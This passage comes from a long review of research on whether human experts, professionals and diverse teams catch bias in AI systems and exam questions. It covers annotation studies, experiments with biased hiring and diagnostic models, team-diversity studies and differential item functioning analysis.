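The crowd workers' majority label agreed poorly with the activists' label, with a kappa of 0.34. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.70 on tweets that the crowd workers labelled unanimously. Waseem therefore suggests that experts should concentrate on the tweets that crowd workers disagree about, which would reduce the amount of abuse experts have to read. But no expert would then check a mistake that all the crowd workers made.

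Waseem also reports that programs trained on the activists' labels outperformed those trained on the crowd's. With the best features, they scored about 91 and 86 out of 100 respectively on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. But he tested each program against labels from the same group that had trained it, so the higher score may only mean that the activists' labels were easier to predict. A program that always answered "neither", the most common label, would have scored about 78 against the activists' labels and 71 against the crowd's. That gap of about 7 points is larger than the gap of about 5 between the trained programs, so the study is weak evidence that expert labels produce better systems.

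Calling the activists experts also makes their judgement the standard. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), a study of 109 annotators who labelled tweets for sexism, found that the annotators' political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes affected how often they agreed with experts. An agreement score cannot distinguish annotators who missed sexism from those who defined it differently.

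### Local knowledge in Chicago

Expertise is easier to verify when it consists of facts that other people don't know. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) studied 1,851 tweets with pictures, posted by 173 users connected to a young Chicago gang member who had died in 2014. They wanted to train a program to detect aggression and grief to help prevent violence. A local violence-prevention organisation found them two domain experts, a community member and an outreach worker, both African American and in their twenties. Two social work students, one African American and one White, labelled the same tweets for aggression, loss and substance use.

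The students had studied the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing users' accounts and practised on 100 posts. The researchers gave the local experts no definitions of the labels because they wanted to learn from them what aggression and loss looked like in that community.

In interviews, the experts explained details that the students had missed. One recognised a handmade card as the kind prisoners make and send home, and labelled the picture as loss. Both identified a drawing of several faces as portraits of local rappers who had been killed. They could also distinguish "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. A program trained by people who cannot tell these gestures apart may classify an insult to a gang as loyalty to it.

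The advantage varied by label. The students' labels correlated strongly with the experts' for loss (0.84) and substance use (0.78), but only weakly for aggression (0.38). The two experts agreed with each other moderately well about aggression (0.54), while the two students hardly agreed at all (0.23). Training seems to have prepared the students to label loss and substance use but not aggression, which has the most serious consequences because police or schools could treat a young person marked as aggressive as a threat.

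Patton and colleagues had two people in each group, so they cannot separate local knowledge from individual habits. The experts also worked quickly and admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. Their knowledge came from both outreach work and living in the community, so the study supports the value of lived experience as much as that of professional expertise.

### Recruiters and bankers with a discriminatory AI

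Professionals who use an AI system at work have less time for each judgement and usually see its recommendation before they decide. This creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The opposite tendency, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would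 do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some had the fair AI and some had the generic one. Participants earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more money.

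Participants did not have to discover the bias themselves, because the researchers told them which kind of AI they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how the AI graded each characteristic, so a participant could see that an applicant had gained points for being male. Participants still followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one.

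They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Although the AI's influence was weak, it changed who was disadvantaged. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. Participants' own preferences for a gender or nationality affected their choices as much with an AI as without one, so fair advice did not stop them from discriminating.

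The incentives probably contributed, since reviewers who know about a bias also need a reason to act on it. In the hiring task, the generic AI predicted performance correctly 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, so ignoring the discriminatory advice could cost a participant money. The experiment paid nothing for treating applicants equally. In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 participants described similar pressures at work. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

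### Clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62% were concerned that AI could replicate human biases. A 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, tested whether clinicians would notice that a model they were using was biased.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, examined test results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician's cases included two without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient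 aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

About half of the participants also saw a heatmap explanation, which marked the areas of the X-ray the model had relied on. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is a sign of age, not pneumonia. Without AI, clinicians made the right judgement 73% of the time.

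Change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians. Jabbour told the magazine that her team thought the heatmaps were obviously faulty and had expected participants to stop trusting the model.

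This is a fairly clear case of automation bias, because the clinicians had the X-rays and did better without the advice. The effect may be weaker in a real hospital, where they could examine the patient and would have had many weeks to learn how the model behaved. Participants did the study online and were younger than average. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes another study, of a psychiatric medication tool, in which explanations also failed to protect clinicians from intentionally poor recommendations.

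### Recruiters at Jobindex

A study of real recruiting had a more favourable result. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the recommendations before searching the database themselves, or go straight to searching. They contacted about 23 candidates per vacancy. The search results did not show candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth or gender.

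The researchers measured fairness by dividing the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men who were. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to be selected. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names. To represent an AI working alone, they took as many names from the top of its list as the recruiter had contacted.

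| Candidates | Ratio of women's to men's selection rates |
|---|---|
| Top AI recommendations, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who looked at the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – of these, found among the recommendations | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters and AI together therefore came closest to equal rates. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts" and suggest that seeing the recommendations may have influenced later searches.

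The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because recruiters chose which vacancies to use the recommendations for, often according to the industry or how difficult the job seemed. On the vacancies for which they looked at the list, the ratio for the AI's own top candidates was 0.710. Since the figure for all vacancies was 0.699, it must have been about 0.68 where they skipped the list. The AI, which had no idea whether anyone would look, was thus already about 0.03 closer to parity on the first kind of vacancy. That is most of the 0.041 by which the recruiters who looked at the list did better than those who skipped it. (The article's text gives this last difference as 0.063, but its table supports the smaller number.)

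A comparison within the same vacancies is more convincing. When recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio rose from 0.710 for the AI's top candidates to 0.791 for the recommended candidates they contacted. Recruiters contacted women about a fifth more often than men among the recommended candidates they viewed.

They may have done this without noticing any bias. If the AI ranked women too low, the women who made the list would be better qualified on average than the men, and a recruiter who looked only at qualifications would choose more women. Kaya and Bogers suggest instead that recruiters were aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters could sometimes have guessed a candidate's gender from the rest of the CV, just as a statistical model predicted gender from the anonymised teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied.

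A ratio closer to 1 is also not necessarily fairer. The researchers compared selected candidates with everyone whose CV was available, including people unqualified for the vacancy. If more of the vacancies were for electricians than for nurses, a ratio below 1 could arise without discrimination. Yet when the researchers compared candidates only with others in the same field, women were still underrepresented in most fields. In childcare, where women supplied 64% of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. Women had the higher rate in only 13 of 87 job categories. The study also ends when a recruiter contacts a candidate, so it cannot show who got the job.

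### Why the results differ

The European and Danish results differ partly because the researchers compared different things. Gaudeul and colleagues compared professionals who had an AI with professionals who worked alone, and found that the generic AI made their choices worse for women. They did not report what the AI would have chosen by itself. The AI strongly favoured men, but participants followed it only loosely, so they very probably chose more women than it would have.

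On this view, the two studies partly agree. In both, combining people with an AI produced a result between what each would have produced separately. The candidates whom Jobindex recruiters contacted from the AI's list had a ratio of 0.791, between the AI's 0.710 and the 0.813 for recruiters who did not use the list. People can reduce an AI's bias whenever their own is weaker or points in the other direction, but if theirs is stronger, the outcome is worse than the AI's.

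The tasks also differed in how much independent work they allowed. Jobindex recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could ignore the recommendations, add people the AI had missed and search again. The European professionals had to choose one of two applicants, with the AI's grade shown beside each. The American clinicians could have diagnosed the patient from the X-ray and test results, but they could already see the model's answer.

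The reviewers also saw different information. Jobindex concealed gender, while the European experiment displayed gender, nationality and the AI's grades for both candidates. Concealing gender limits reviewers' own discrimination but also makes the system's discrimination harder to notice, because reviewers can't see that a list contains few women if it doesn't show gender.

Experience does not reliably make up for these differences. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying close attention. At Jobindex itself, differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in the gender ratio, so assigning vacancies to the fairest recruiters would have achieved little.

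None of the three studies shows professionals discovering a pattern-level bias from individual cases, and a calculation based on Jobindex suggests how difficult that would be. Suppose equal numbers of suitable men and women are available, and a recruiter contacts 23 people. With a ratio of 0.7 women to each man, the list will contain nine or ten women on average, instead of eleven or twelve. But about one in five lists drawn without bias would contain nine women or fewer. A recruiter who knew everyone's gender would need to combine about 13 lists before the shortfall clearly exceeded what chance would produce.

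Medical cases have the same limitation. Pneumonia is common in old age, so a high score for one 82-year-old looks reasonable. A clinician would have to compare the model's scores for many older and younger patients with similar lungs to see that it is reacting to age. The heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment did show evidence of the bias in each case, but clinicians still did not use it. Better information about individual cases may therefore not be enough, although training clinicians to recognize faulty heatmaps might help.

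Checking everything does not solve the problem either. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

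Experts may contribute more by examining the system as a whole. The *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends looking at which characteristics influence a model's results across all patients, and at measures of how the model treats each group. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarizes the Joint Research Centre's study, proposes showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

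Domain knowledge also helps reviewers question how developers built a system. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, advises them to ask whether a tool's developers studied patients like their own, how the tool performs for subgroups, and how the developers defined the label it predicts. A doctor who asked the last question about the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have learned that it predicted spending rather than illness.

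## Whether diverse development teams produce less biased systems

Developers have usually chosen the data and written the code by the time reviewers see a system. Many people therefore want more diverse development teams, so that less bias gets into the system. Women or members of minorities might individually build less biased systems, or people from different groups might make different mistakes, which the team could then correct.

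### An experiment with 400 engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested both possibilities. They asked about 400 machine learning engineers to build programs that predict people's maths skills from the biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were taking a machine learning course at a research university and did the task as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with almost four years' experience on average. Each program made predictions for the same 20,000 people, or 8.2 million predictions in all. The data came from an international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew how everyone had scored on a standard test.

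They randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

- representative training data
- skewed training data
- the skewed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased
- the skewed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for an unrepresentative sample

In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed data as a "dataset of convenience", biased against women and in line with stereotypes about who is good at maths. To measure bias, they compared each program's predictions with the real scores. They also ran a correspondence experiment on the programs, using pairs of people who differed only in gender.

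The skewed data caused most of the bias. Engineers who received representative data spent more hours on their programs and responded more to rewards for accuracy, and this extra effort accounted for a third of the data's benefit.

The researchers found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers with low scores on an implicit association test did so. The test is a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, here between gender and careers.

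This null result is more informative about women than about Black or Latino engineers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or roughly 115 people, while only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people, five in each condition. Even for women, the paper gives no estimate of the difference or its margin of error, so a modest advantage is still possible. The engineers also had little opportunity to draw on personal experience, because predicting test scores from survey records is very different from recognising a coded insult. None of them had to review a colleague's work.

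Another possible reason is that people check their work less when the result looks right. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, gave applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation a programming task in which a simple coding mistake led to an expected result for some and a surprising one for others. Applicants were about 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was surprising. If male and female engineers both expect men to score higher in maths, a program that exaggerates the gap may not make either of them suspicious.

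### How a mixed team can do better when no member does

Cowgill and colleagues did find that two men's programs were more likely to make the same mistakes about the same people than a man's and a woman's were. Averaging two engineers' predictions therefore improved accuracy more for mixed pairs than for pairs of men.

The reason is similar to the one that makes shared blind spots costly on a review panel. If two programs each have a typical error of *s* and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is

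*s* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

Suppose two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points. Averaging their predictions reduces the typical error to only 9.5 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, but to 7.1 if the errors are uncorrelated. The second program is equally accurate in both cases, so its author can improve the average by making different errors without being more accurate.

This finding supports mixed teams, but not the idea that women or minority engineers individually notice more bias. VentureBeat misinterpreted the study and had to correct the headline and text of its report. According to the corrected article, engineers were about equally biased as individuals, but men were more likely to repeat each other's errors.

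However, predictions can become more accurate without becoming less biased. If a man's program and a woman's program both underestimate women by five points, their average does too. Averaging cancels biases only when they run in opposite directions. Cowgill and colleagues report that mixed pairs improved performance, but do not report that they narrowed the gap between men and women.

The engineers in these pairs also worked alone, and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards. A real team usually builds one program together, and its members may persuade each other, defer to the most senior person or divide up the work so that only one of them examines the data. Their separate errors may then not cancel out.

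### Reminders and written guidance

An organisation can remind its engineers about bias much more easily than it can change the makeup of its teams. In the experiment, the reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less erratic, but did little to reduce bias.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs turned out worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. The researchers did not randomise who understood the guide, so those who understood it may have been more skilled to begin with. Still, giving engineers only a document seems to be a poor way to teach a method, even when the method works.

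### Student pairs and a loan system

Developers also affect a system's fairness when they decide what it should do, before any data or code exists. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) had 27 randomly formed pairs of software students discuss 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system and rate each from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, eight were neutral and eight put fairness at risk, such as one that flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

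After the task, the students privately filled in a form about their backgrounds. The researchers then compared 13 pairs that included at least one LGBTQ+ person with 14 pairs in which both students were heterosexual.

Average number of features per pair:

| Decision | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a fair feature top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Rejected an unfair feature | 5.23 | 4.29 |
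| Gave an unfair feature a middle rating | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Made an error (rejected a fair feature or gave an unfair one top priority) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Magalhães and colleagues conclude that the diverse pairs were more aware of fairness. Those pairs mentioned inclusion more often in their written comments, while the other pairs put more weight on the project's goals and value. But the other pairs gave top priority to more of the features that promote fairness, and one group made about 28 errors while the other made about 32. The researchers used only descriptive statistics because the sample was small, so they did not test whether chance could explain any of the differences.

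The diverse pairs may not have made fewer errors than the others. Every pair rated 16 features that affected fairness, so the counts of its decisions about them should add up to 16. The published averages, including middle ratings for fair features, add up to 15.92 for the diverse pairs and 16.08 for the others. If the other figures are right and no pair left a rating blank, the average number of errors should be 2.23 for the diverse pairs and 2.21 for the others. On the same assumptions, both groups gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 unfair features per pair. The main difference is that diverse pairs more often rejected an unfair feature where other pairs gave it a 2 or a 3. That could matter in a real project, where a low-priority feature may still get built later.

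The researchers also chose the comparison after collecting the data. They had asked about gender, race, disability and other characteristics too, and chose sexual orientation because it divided the pairs into groups of similar size. They had a good reason not to ask about orientation beforehand, since students might not want to disclose it to a partner or a teacher. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as gender, that affected the ratings. A pair of two gay students would also have counted as diverse, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pairing people of different orientations from the effect of having an LGBTQ+ person in the pair.

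### What developers say about their own teams

Interviews can show how a real team came to notice a problem, which these experiments do not. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The projects included a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company.

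The interviewees credited diversity with six benefits:

- bringing in perspectives that help to identify bias
- encouraging empathy with users
- counteracting systemic discrimination
- making decisions more inclusive
- combining different kinds of expertise
- acting as a general safeguard

Their examples are more informative than these categories. One participant said the team had treated accessibility as a side issue until working with a deaf colleague made them rethink their product's design. Another described revising a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

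Such accounts show how a team member's experience can change a design, and they suggest what to test. They cannot show how often this happens or whether a less diverse team would have missed the same problem. They also cannot show that the finished systems were less biased, because the researchers did not measure the systems' outputs or compare them with those of other teams' systems. The deaf colleague's contribution is a special case, since a deaf person is likely to know far more about sign language and its users than most developers do. It strongly supports including the people a product is meant for, but is weaker evidence for the value of diversity in general.

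The participants may also have been inclined to give favourable answers, because the interviewers knew who they were and asked about a goal that most people in the field approve of. Nobody reported conflict or tension caused by diversity, although other research on software teams has found both. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect what participants felt comfortable saying. The sample was also limited, as 20 of the 25 participants were White and only one was Black.

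### Which differences between people matter

A team cannot recruit for every kind of diversity at once. Academic peer review allows several kinds to be compared, because several people independently assess the same paper. *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024) uses reviews of 4,991 papers submitted to the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The reviewers were looking for scientific strengths and weaknesses, not social bias, but the problem of overlapping judgements is similar.

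Goyal and colleagues compared pairs of reviewers of the same paper, because a paper that spans several fields tends to attract both varied reviewers and varied comments, which would make a simple comparison between papers misleading. When one reviewer worked on the same topics as a second but on different topics from a third, they compared the combined coverage of the first and second with that of the first and third. They also adjusted for the reviewers' expertise and other differences between them.

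They used language models and word matching to measure how much of the paper's abstract a pair of reviews touched on, how many types of comment and criteria (such as originality or clarity) the reviews included, and how much the two reviews repeated each other.

| Difference between the two reviewers | More of the paper covered | More criteria covered | Less repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topic | Yes | No evidence | Yes |
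| Seniority | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Publication network | No evidence | Yes | Yes |
| Employer | No evidence | No evidence | Yes |
| Region of the world | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Differences in research topic had the largest effect on coverage, about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in seniority and publication network had statistically clear effects, but these were less than 0.01, which is small in practice. Two people belong to different publication networks if they have never written a paper together and share no co-author. A lack of data alone does not explain the result for region, because it rests on 1,432 comparisons, more than for any other kind of diversity.

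Geography may matter more when reviewers look for social bias. A machine learning proof is the same in every country, but medical advice can contain the wrong emergency number, as the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench showed. Goyal and colleagues did not study gender or race, so we cannot tell from their results whether diversity in either widens the coverage of reviews. They did find that people can differ in one respect and still make much the same comments. An organisation that wants broader scrutiny therefore needs to consider which differences are relevant to the task.

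Reviewers who knew more about a paper's subject also covered more of it and repeated each other less on every measure, so organisations don't have to choose between varied reviewers and competent ones. The study did not check whether the additional comments were correct, but senior reviewers rated reviews from diverse pairs no lower in quality than others.

### Using a procedure to supply a missing perspective

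If what matters is considering a product from another person's point of view, a structured method might let a team do some of this without recruiting that person. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, studied three teams that used such a method on their own AI products. One product explained how an AI plays a board game, another warned vineyards of frost and the third gave irrigation advice. The teams had 13 members in total, four of them women.

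The method, GenderMag, is based on five ways people differ in their approach to technology: attitude to risk, confidence with computers, reasons for using technology, how much information they gather before acting, and whether they learn by following a process or by tinkering. Men and women differ in these ways on average, although individuals vary widely. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) points out that GenderMag relies only on these styles, not on anyone's gender identity.

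All three teams evaluated their products from the point of view of "Abi", a fictional user who avoids risk, is less confident with computers than their peers and wants full information before acting. Teams could choose Abi's age, job and pronouns, and the irrigation team made Abi a 49-year-old male farm manager. At each step of a task, the team had to answer in writing whether Abi would think of the next goal, whether Abi would take the right action and whether Abi would then know it had worked. They had to give a reason for every "no" or "maybe".

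The teams found 83 faults in how their products presented the AI's output, and fixed 47 of them. The irrigation team, for example, realised that Abi might not see why a graph of soil moisture was worth studying. They first added a blue rectangle to show when to water the field, then replaced it with a picture of a tap because they decided that Abi would not know what the rectangle meant.

These faults were predictions about a fictional person, so they needed testing on real users. Other researchers gave the game team's product to 69 people with no formal background in AI. About half used the original version and the rest used the corrected one. People with the corrected version understood the AI's reasoning significantly better, but they were no better at predicting its next move. The researchers' measure of gender equity in understanding improved by 45%.

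This is encouraging evidence that a procedure can supply part of what a more diverse team would. It does not prove that the two are interchangeable, because Anderson and colleagues did not compare these teams with teams that worked without the method or teams that had more women. One or two researchers also took part in the sessions where teams looked for faults, which may have increased the number found. The method is designed for products that are harder for some people to use, so it would not have revealed the skewed data in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment or the unequal error rates in *Gender Shades*.

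The sessions may have worked better than Cowgill and colleagues' written guide because the teams had to answer each question together before moving to the next step, whereas an engineer can skim a guide and carry on as before.

A procedure can also miss problems. In the first five sessions, the teams found 54 faults, but nobody considered that Abi might not believe the AI. GenderMag predates AI products of this kind and had no question about it. When the researchers asked how to improve the method, the game team pointed out that an AI can be wrong even when the user has made no mistake and the interface works properly. The researchers then added a question about what Abi would do if she or he doubted the output. One member of the frost-warning team said of its product, "The assumption is that you believe me," and the team discovered that the product gave users who doubted it nothing to do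 next.

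## What bias review panels achieve in educational testing

Publishers of school and professional exams have looked for biased questions for much longer than AI developers have looked for biased outputs. By 1980 many of them used reviewers to remove questions that seemed unfair to one sex or race. Because thousands of people answer the same exam questions, researchers can compare a reviewer's opinion of a question with how different groups did on it, which most studies of bias reviewers can't do.

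### What panels look for

Test makers often have a bias and sensitivity panel read the questions before an exam is used. Plake (1995), in *Differential Item Functioning In Licensure Tests*, describes panels of people who know the groups of concern well and look for questions that might offend or mislead members of those groups. The test maker then usually revises or drops the questions the panel identifies.

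*Item Bias Review* (Hambleton and Rodgers, 1995) suggests prompts for such a panel. Some concern fairness, such as whether a test question portrays a group positively. Others concern bias, such as whether a test question contains words or situations that one group is less likely to know. One real test question asked pupils to compare the weights of several objects, including a football, which girls were less likely to have handled. Another asked for an object that began with the same sound as "hand". The correct answer was "heart", but Black pupils more often chose "car", because a car was a "hog" in Black slang. They understood the task but lost the mark. A reviewer who didn't know the slang would probably have approved the question.

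Panels also look for stereotypes and demeaning language. Hambleton and Rodgers note that such material may not make a question harder, but it can put candidates off and so lower their performance.

### Differential item functioning

A gap between two groups' results does not show that a question is unfair, because one group may know more about the subject. Suppose that, among both men and women, 40% of low scorers and 80% of high scorers answer a question correctly. If 80% of men and 40% of women are high scorers, then 72% of men and 56% of women will get it right, even though men and women of equal ability are equally likely to do so.

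Researchers therefore compare people of equal ability, which in practice usually means people with the same total score on the test. If their chances of answering a question correctly still depend on their group, the question shows differential item functioning (DIF). The most widely used measure of DIF is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, which compares a reference group, such as men, with a focal group, such as women, at each level of ability:

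*α* = Σ(*A* × *D* / *T*) / Σ(*B* × *C* / *T*)

At each level, *A* and *B* are the numbers of reference-group members who answered correctly and incorrectly, *C* and *D* are the corresponding numbers for the focal group, and *T* is the total. The sums run over all levels. An *α* of 1 means no overall difference, and a higher value means the question is harder for the focal group.

A real analysis normally has a level for every possible score, but two are enough for an example.

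| Level | *A* | *B* | *C* | *D* | *A* × *D* / *T* | *B* × *C* / *T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 14 | 9 |
| High scorers | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 12 | 7 |

Here *α* is 26 / 16, or 1.625. At equal ability, the odds of a correct answer are about 1.6 times as high for the reference group as for the focal group. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker, converts *α* to a scale centred on zero by calculating −2.35 ln *α*, which gives −1.14. Negative values mean the question is harder for the focal group.

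Zieky (2003) explains in *A DIF Primer* how ETS then sorts questions into three categories. Category A contains questions whose value is smaller than 1 in either direction or is not significantly different from zero. Category C contains questions whose value is at least 1.5 in either direction and significantly greater than 1. All other questions go into category B, including the example, which has a *p*-value of about 0.04. With half as many people in every cell, *α* would stay the same, but the *p*-value would rise to about 0.17 and the question would move to category A. The analysis can therefore miss an unfair question when the group is small.

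The odds ratio can also miss a difference that changes direction. If the two groups' results among high scorers were swapped, so that 70 members of the reference group and 80 of the focal group answered correctly, *α* would be exactly 1, even though the question would still favour one group among low scorers and the other among high scorers.

A more basic problem is that the total score includes the questions under suspicion. ETS therefore runs the analysis twice, and the second round's matching score excludes the questions flagged in the first. Plake objects that a score based on fewer questions is less reliable. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the extra step helps when most of the DIF favors one group but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between groups. The analysis fails with or without this step if every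 question is biased against the same group. As Briggs points out in *Differential Item Functioning*, the total score is then biased too, and nothing inside the test can distinguish bias from a real difference in ability.

### Why DIF is not the same as bias

Even a large and genuine DIF value does not prove that a question is unfair. Zieky gives the example of a nursing exam on which women find a question about breast cancer easier than men with the same total score do. The question is fair if every nurse ought to know the answer, but it might not be fair on a general knowledge test for the public. DIF can also arise when the total score mostly measures a different skill from the one the question tests. On a mathematics test made up mostly of algebra, people with equal scores may differ in geometry, so the few geometry questions can show DIF without being unfair.

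Someone therefore has to judge whether the cause of the difference belongs in the exam. To settle a dispute with the Golden Rule Insurance Company, ETS agreed to a method that left this judgement out. It gave preference to questions with the smallest raw gaps between groups, without matching people on ability. Measurement researchers objected that the exam's content would be determined by these gaps rather than by the plan for what it should cover. By 1987 the president of ETS was calling the settlement a mistake.

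### Comparing reviewers with the statistics

In *A Comparison of a Statistical and Subjective Procedure to Ascertain Item Validity* (1980), Plake compared reviewers' choices with statistical flags on an elementary school achievement test. The two methods agreed little about which questions were biased, although they should roughly match if reviewers can recognise questions that are harder for one group. She advised test makers to give reviewers statistical support.

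A deliberately diverse panel did no better than the one in that comparison, which might have lacked the right people. In *A Comparison of Statistical and Judgmental Methods for Identifying Item Bias*, Schoener (1984) recruited 24 judges who knew the high school mathematics curriculum. Eight were Black, eight White and eight Hispanic, and half of each group were women. Schoener compared their ratings of the questions, made on a structured form, with an analysis of answers from 1,064 students and found no significant agreement between the two for either ethnicity or gender. The judges did not consistently agree with each other either.

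Schoener's statistics may partly explain the judges' poor predictions. His method estimated three properties of every question, which Plake says generally takes at least 1,000 people. He had about that many in total and had to divide them by ethnicity or gender, so some of the questions he counted as biased were probably false alarms that no judge could have predicted.

Engelhard, Hansche and Rutledge (1990) compared bias reviewers' judgments with DIF statistics on teacher certification tests and also found poor agreement. A few years later, Hambleton and Jones described little agreement between judges and statistics and tried to improve it.

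### Eight questions that nobody could explain

Reviewers might do better if they knew in advance which questions to examine. Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018), in *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, tried this with a British exam for physicians who want to specialise in internal medicine. They analysed 2,773 multiple-choice questions from 14 sittings between 2011 and 2015, using 13,694 attempts by graduates of UK medical schools. On each question, they compared men with women and White with non-White candidates, for a total of 5,546 tests.

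At the 1% significance level, chance alone would produce about 55 positive results. There were 217, so some of the differences were probably real, but nearly all were negligible. Only eight questions showed a medium or large effect. Six of these showed a difference between the sexes, mostly favoring women, and two showed a difference between ethnic groups, both favoring White candidates.

Ten clinicians then examined the eight questions. They included men and women, White and non-White doctors, and people trained in the UK and abroad, and all had experience of postgraduate exams. They worked alone and knew only that each question showed DIF, not which group had done worse. None could convincingly explain any of the eight results.

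None of the eight results would have survived the strictest correction for running 5,546 tests, so Hope and colleagues could not rule out that some or all were due to chance. The exam board withdrew the questions anyway. The researchers also propose a harder test, which they expect reviewers would fail. Reviewers would have to sort a mixture of questions with DIF by sex, questions with DIF by ethnicity and questions with neither.

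The study also shows that reviewing individual questions can explain little of the difference in results between ethnic groups. Hope and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which non-White UK graduates did moderately worse than White graduates across medical exams. Eight unusual questions out of 2,773 cannot account for that gap, so it must have other causes, perhaps candidates' training or working conditions.

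### Statistics first, then a panel

Some exam boards now use statistics to choose what the panel reads. *Beyond the Score* (Joldersma, Kraus and Gottlieb, 2026) describes the process that the American Board of Emergency Medicine has used since 2018. All three authors work or have worked for the board.

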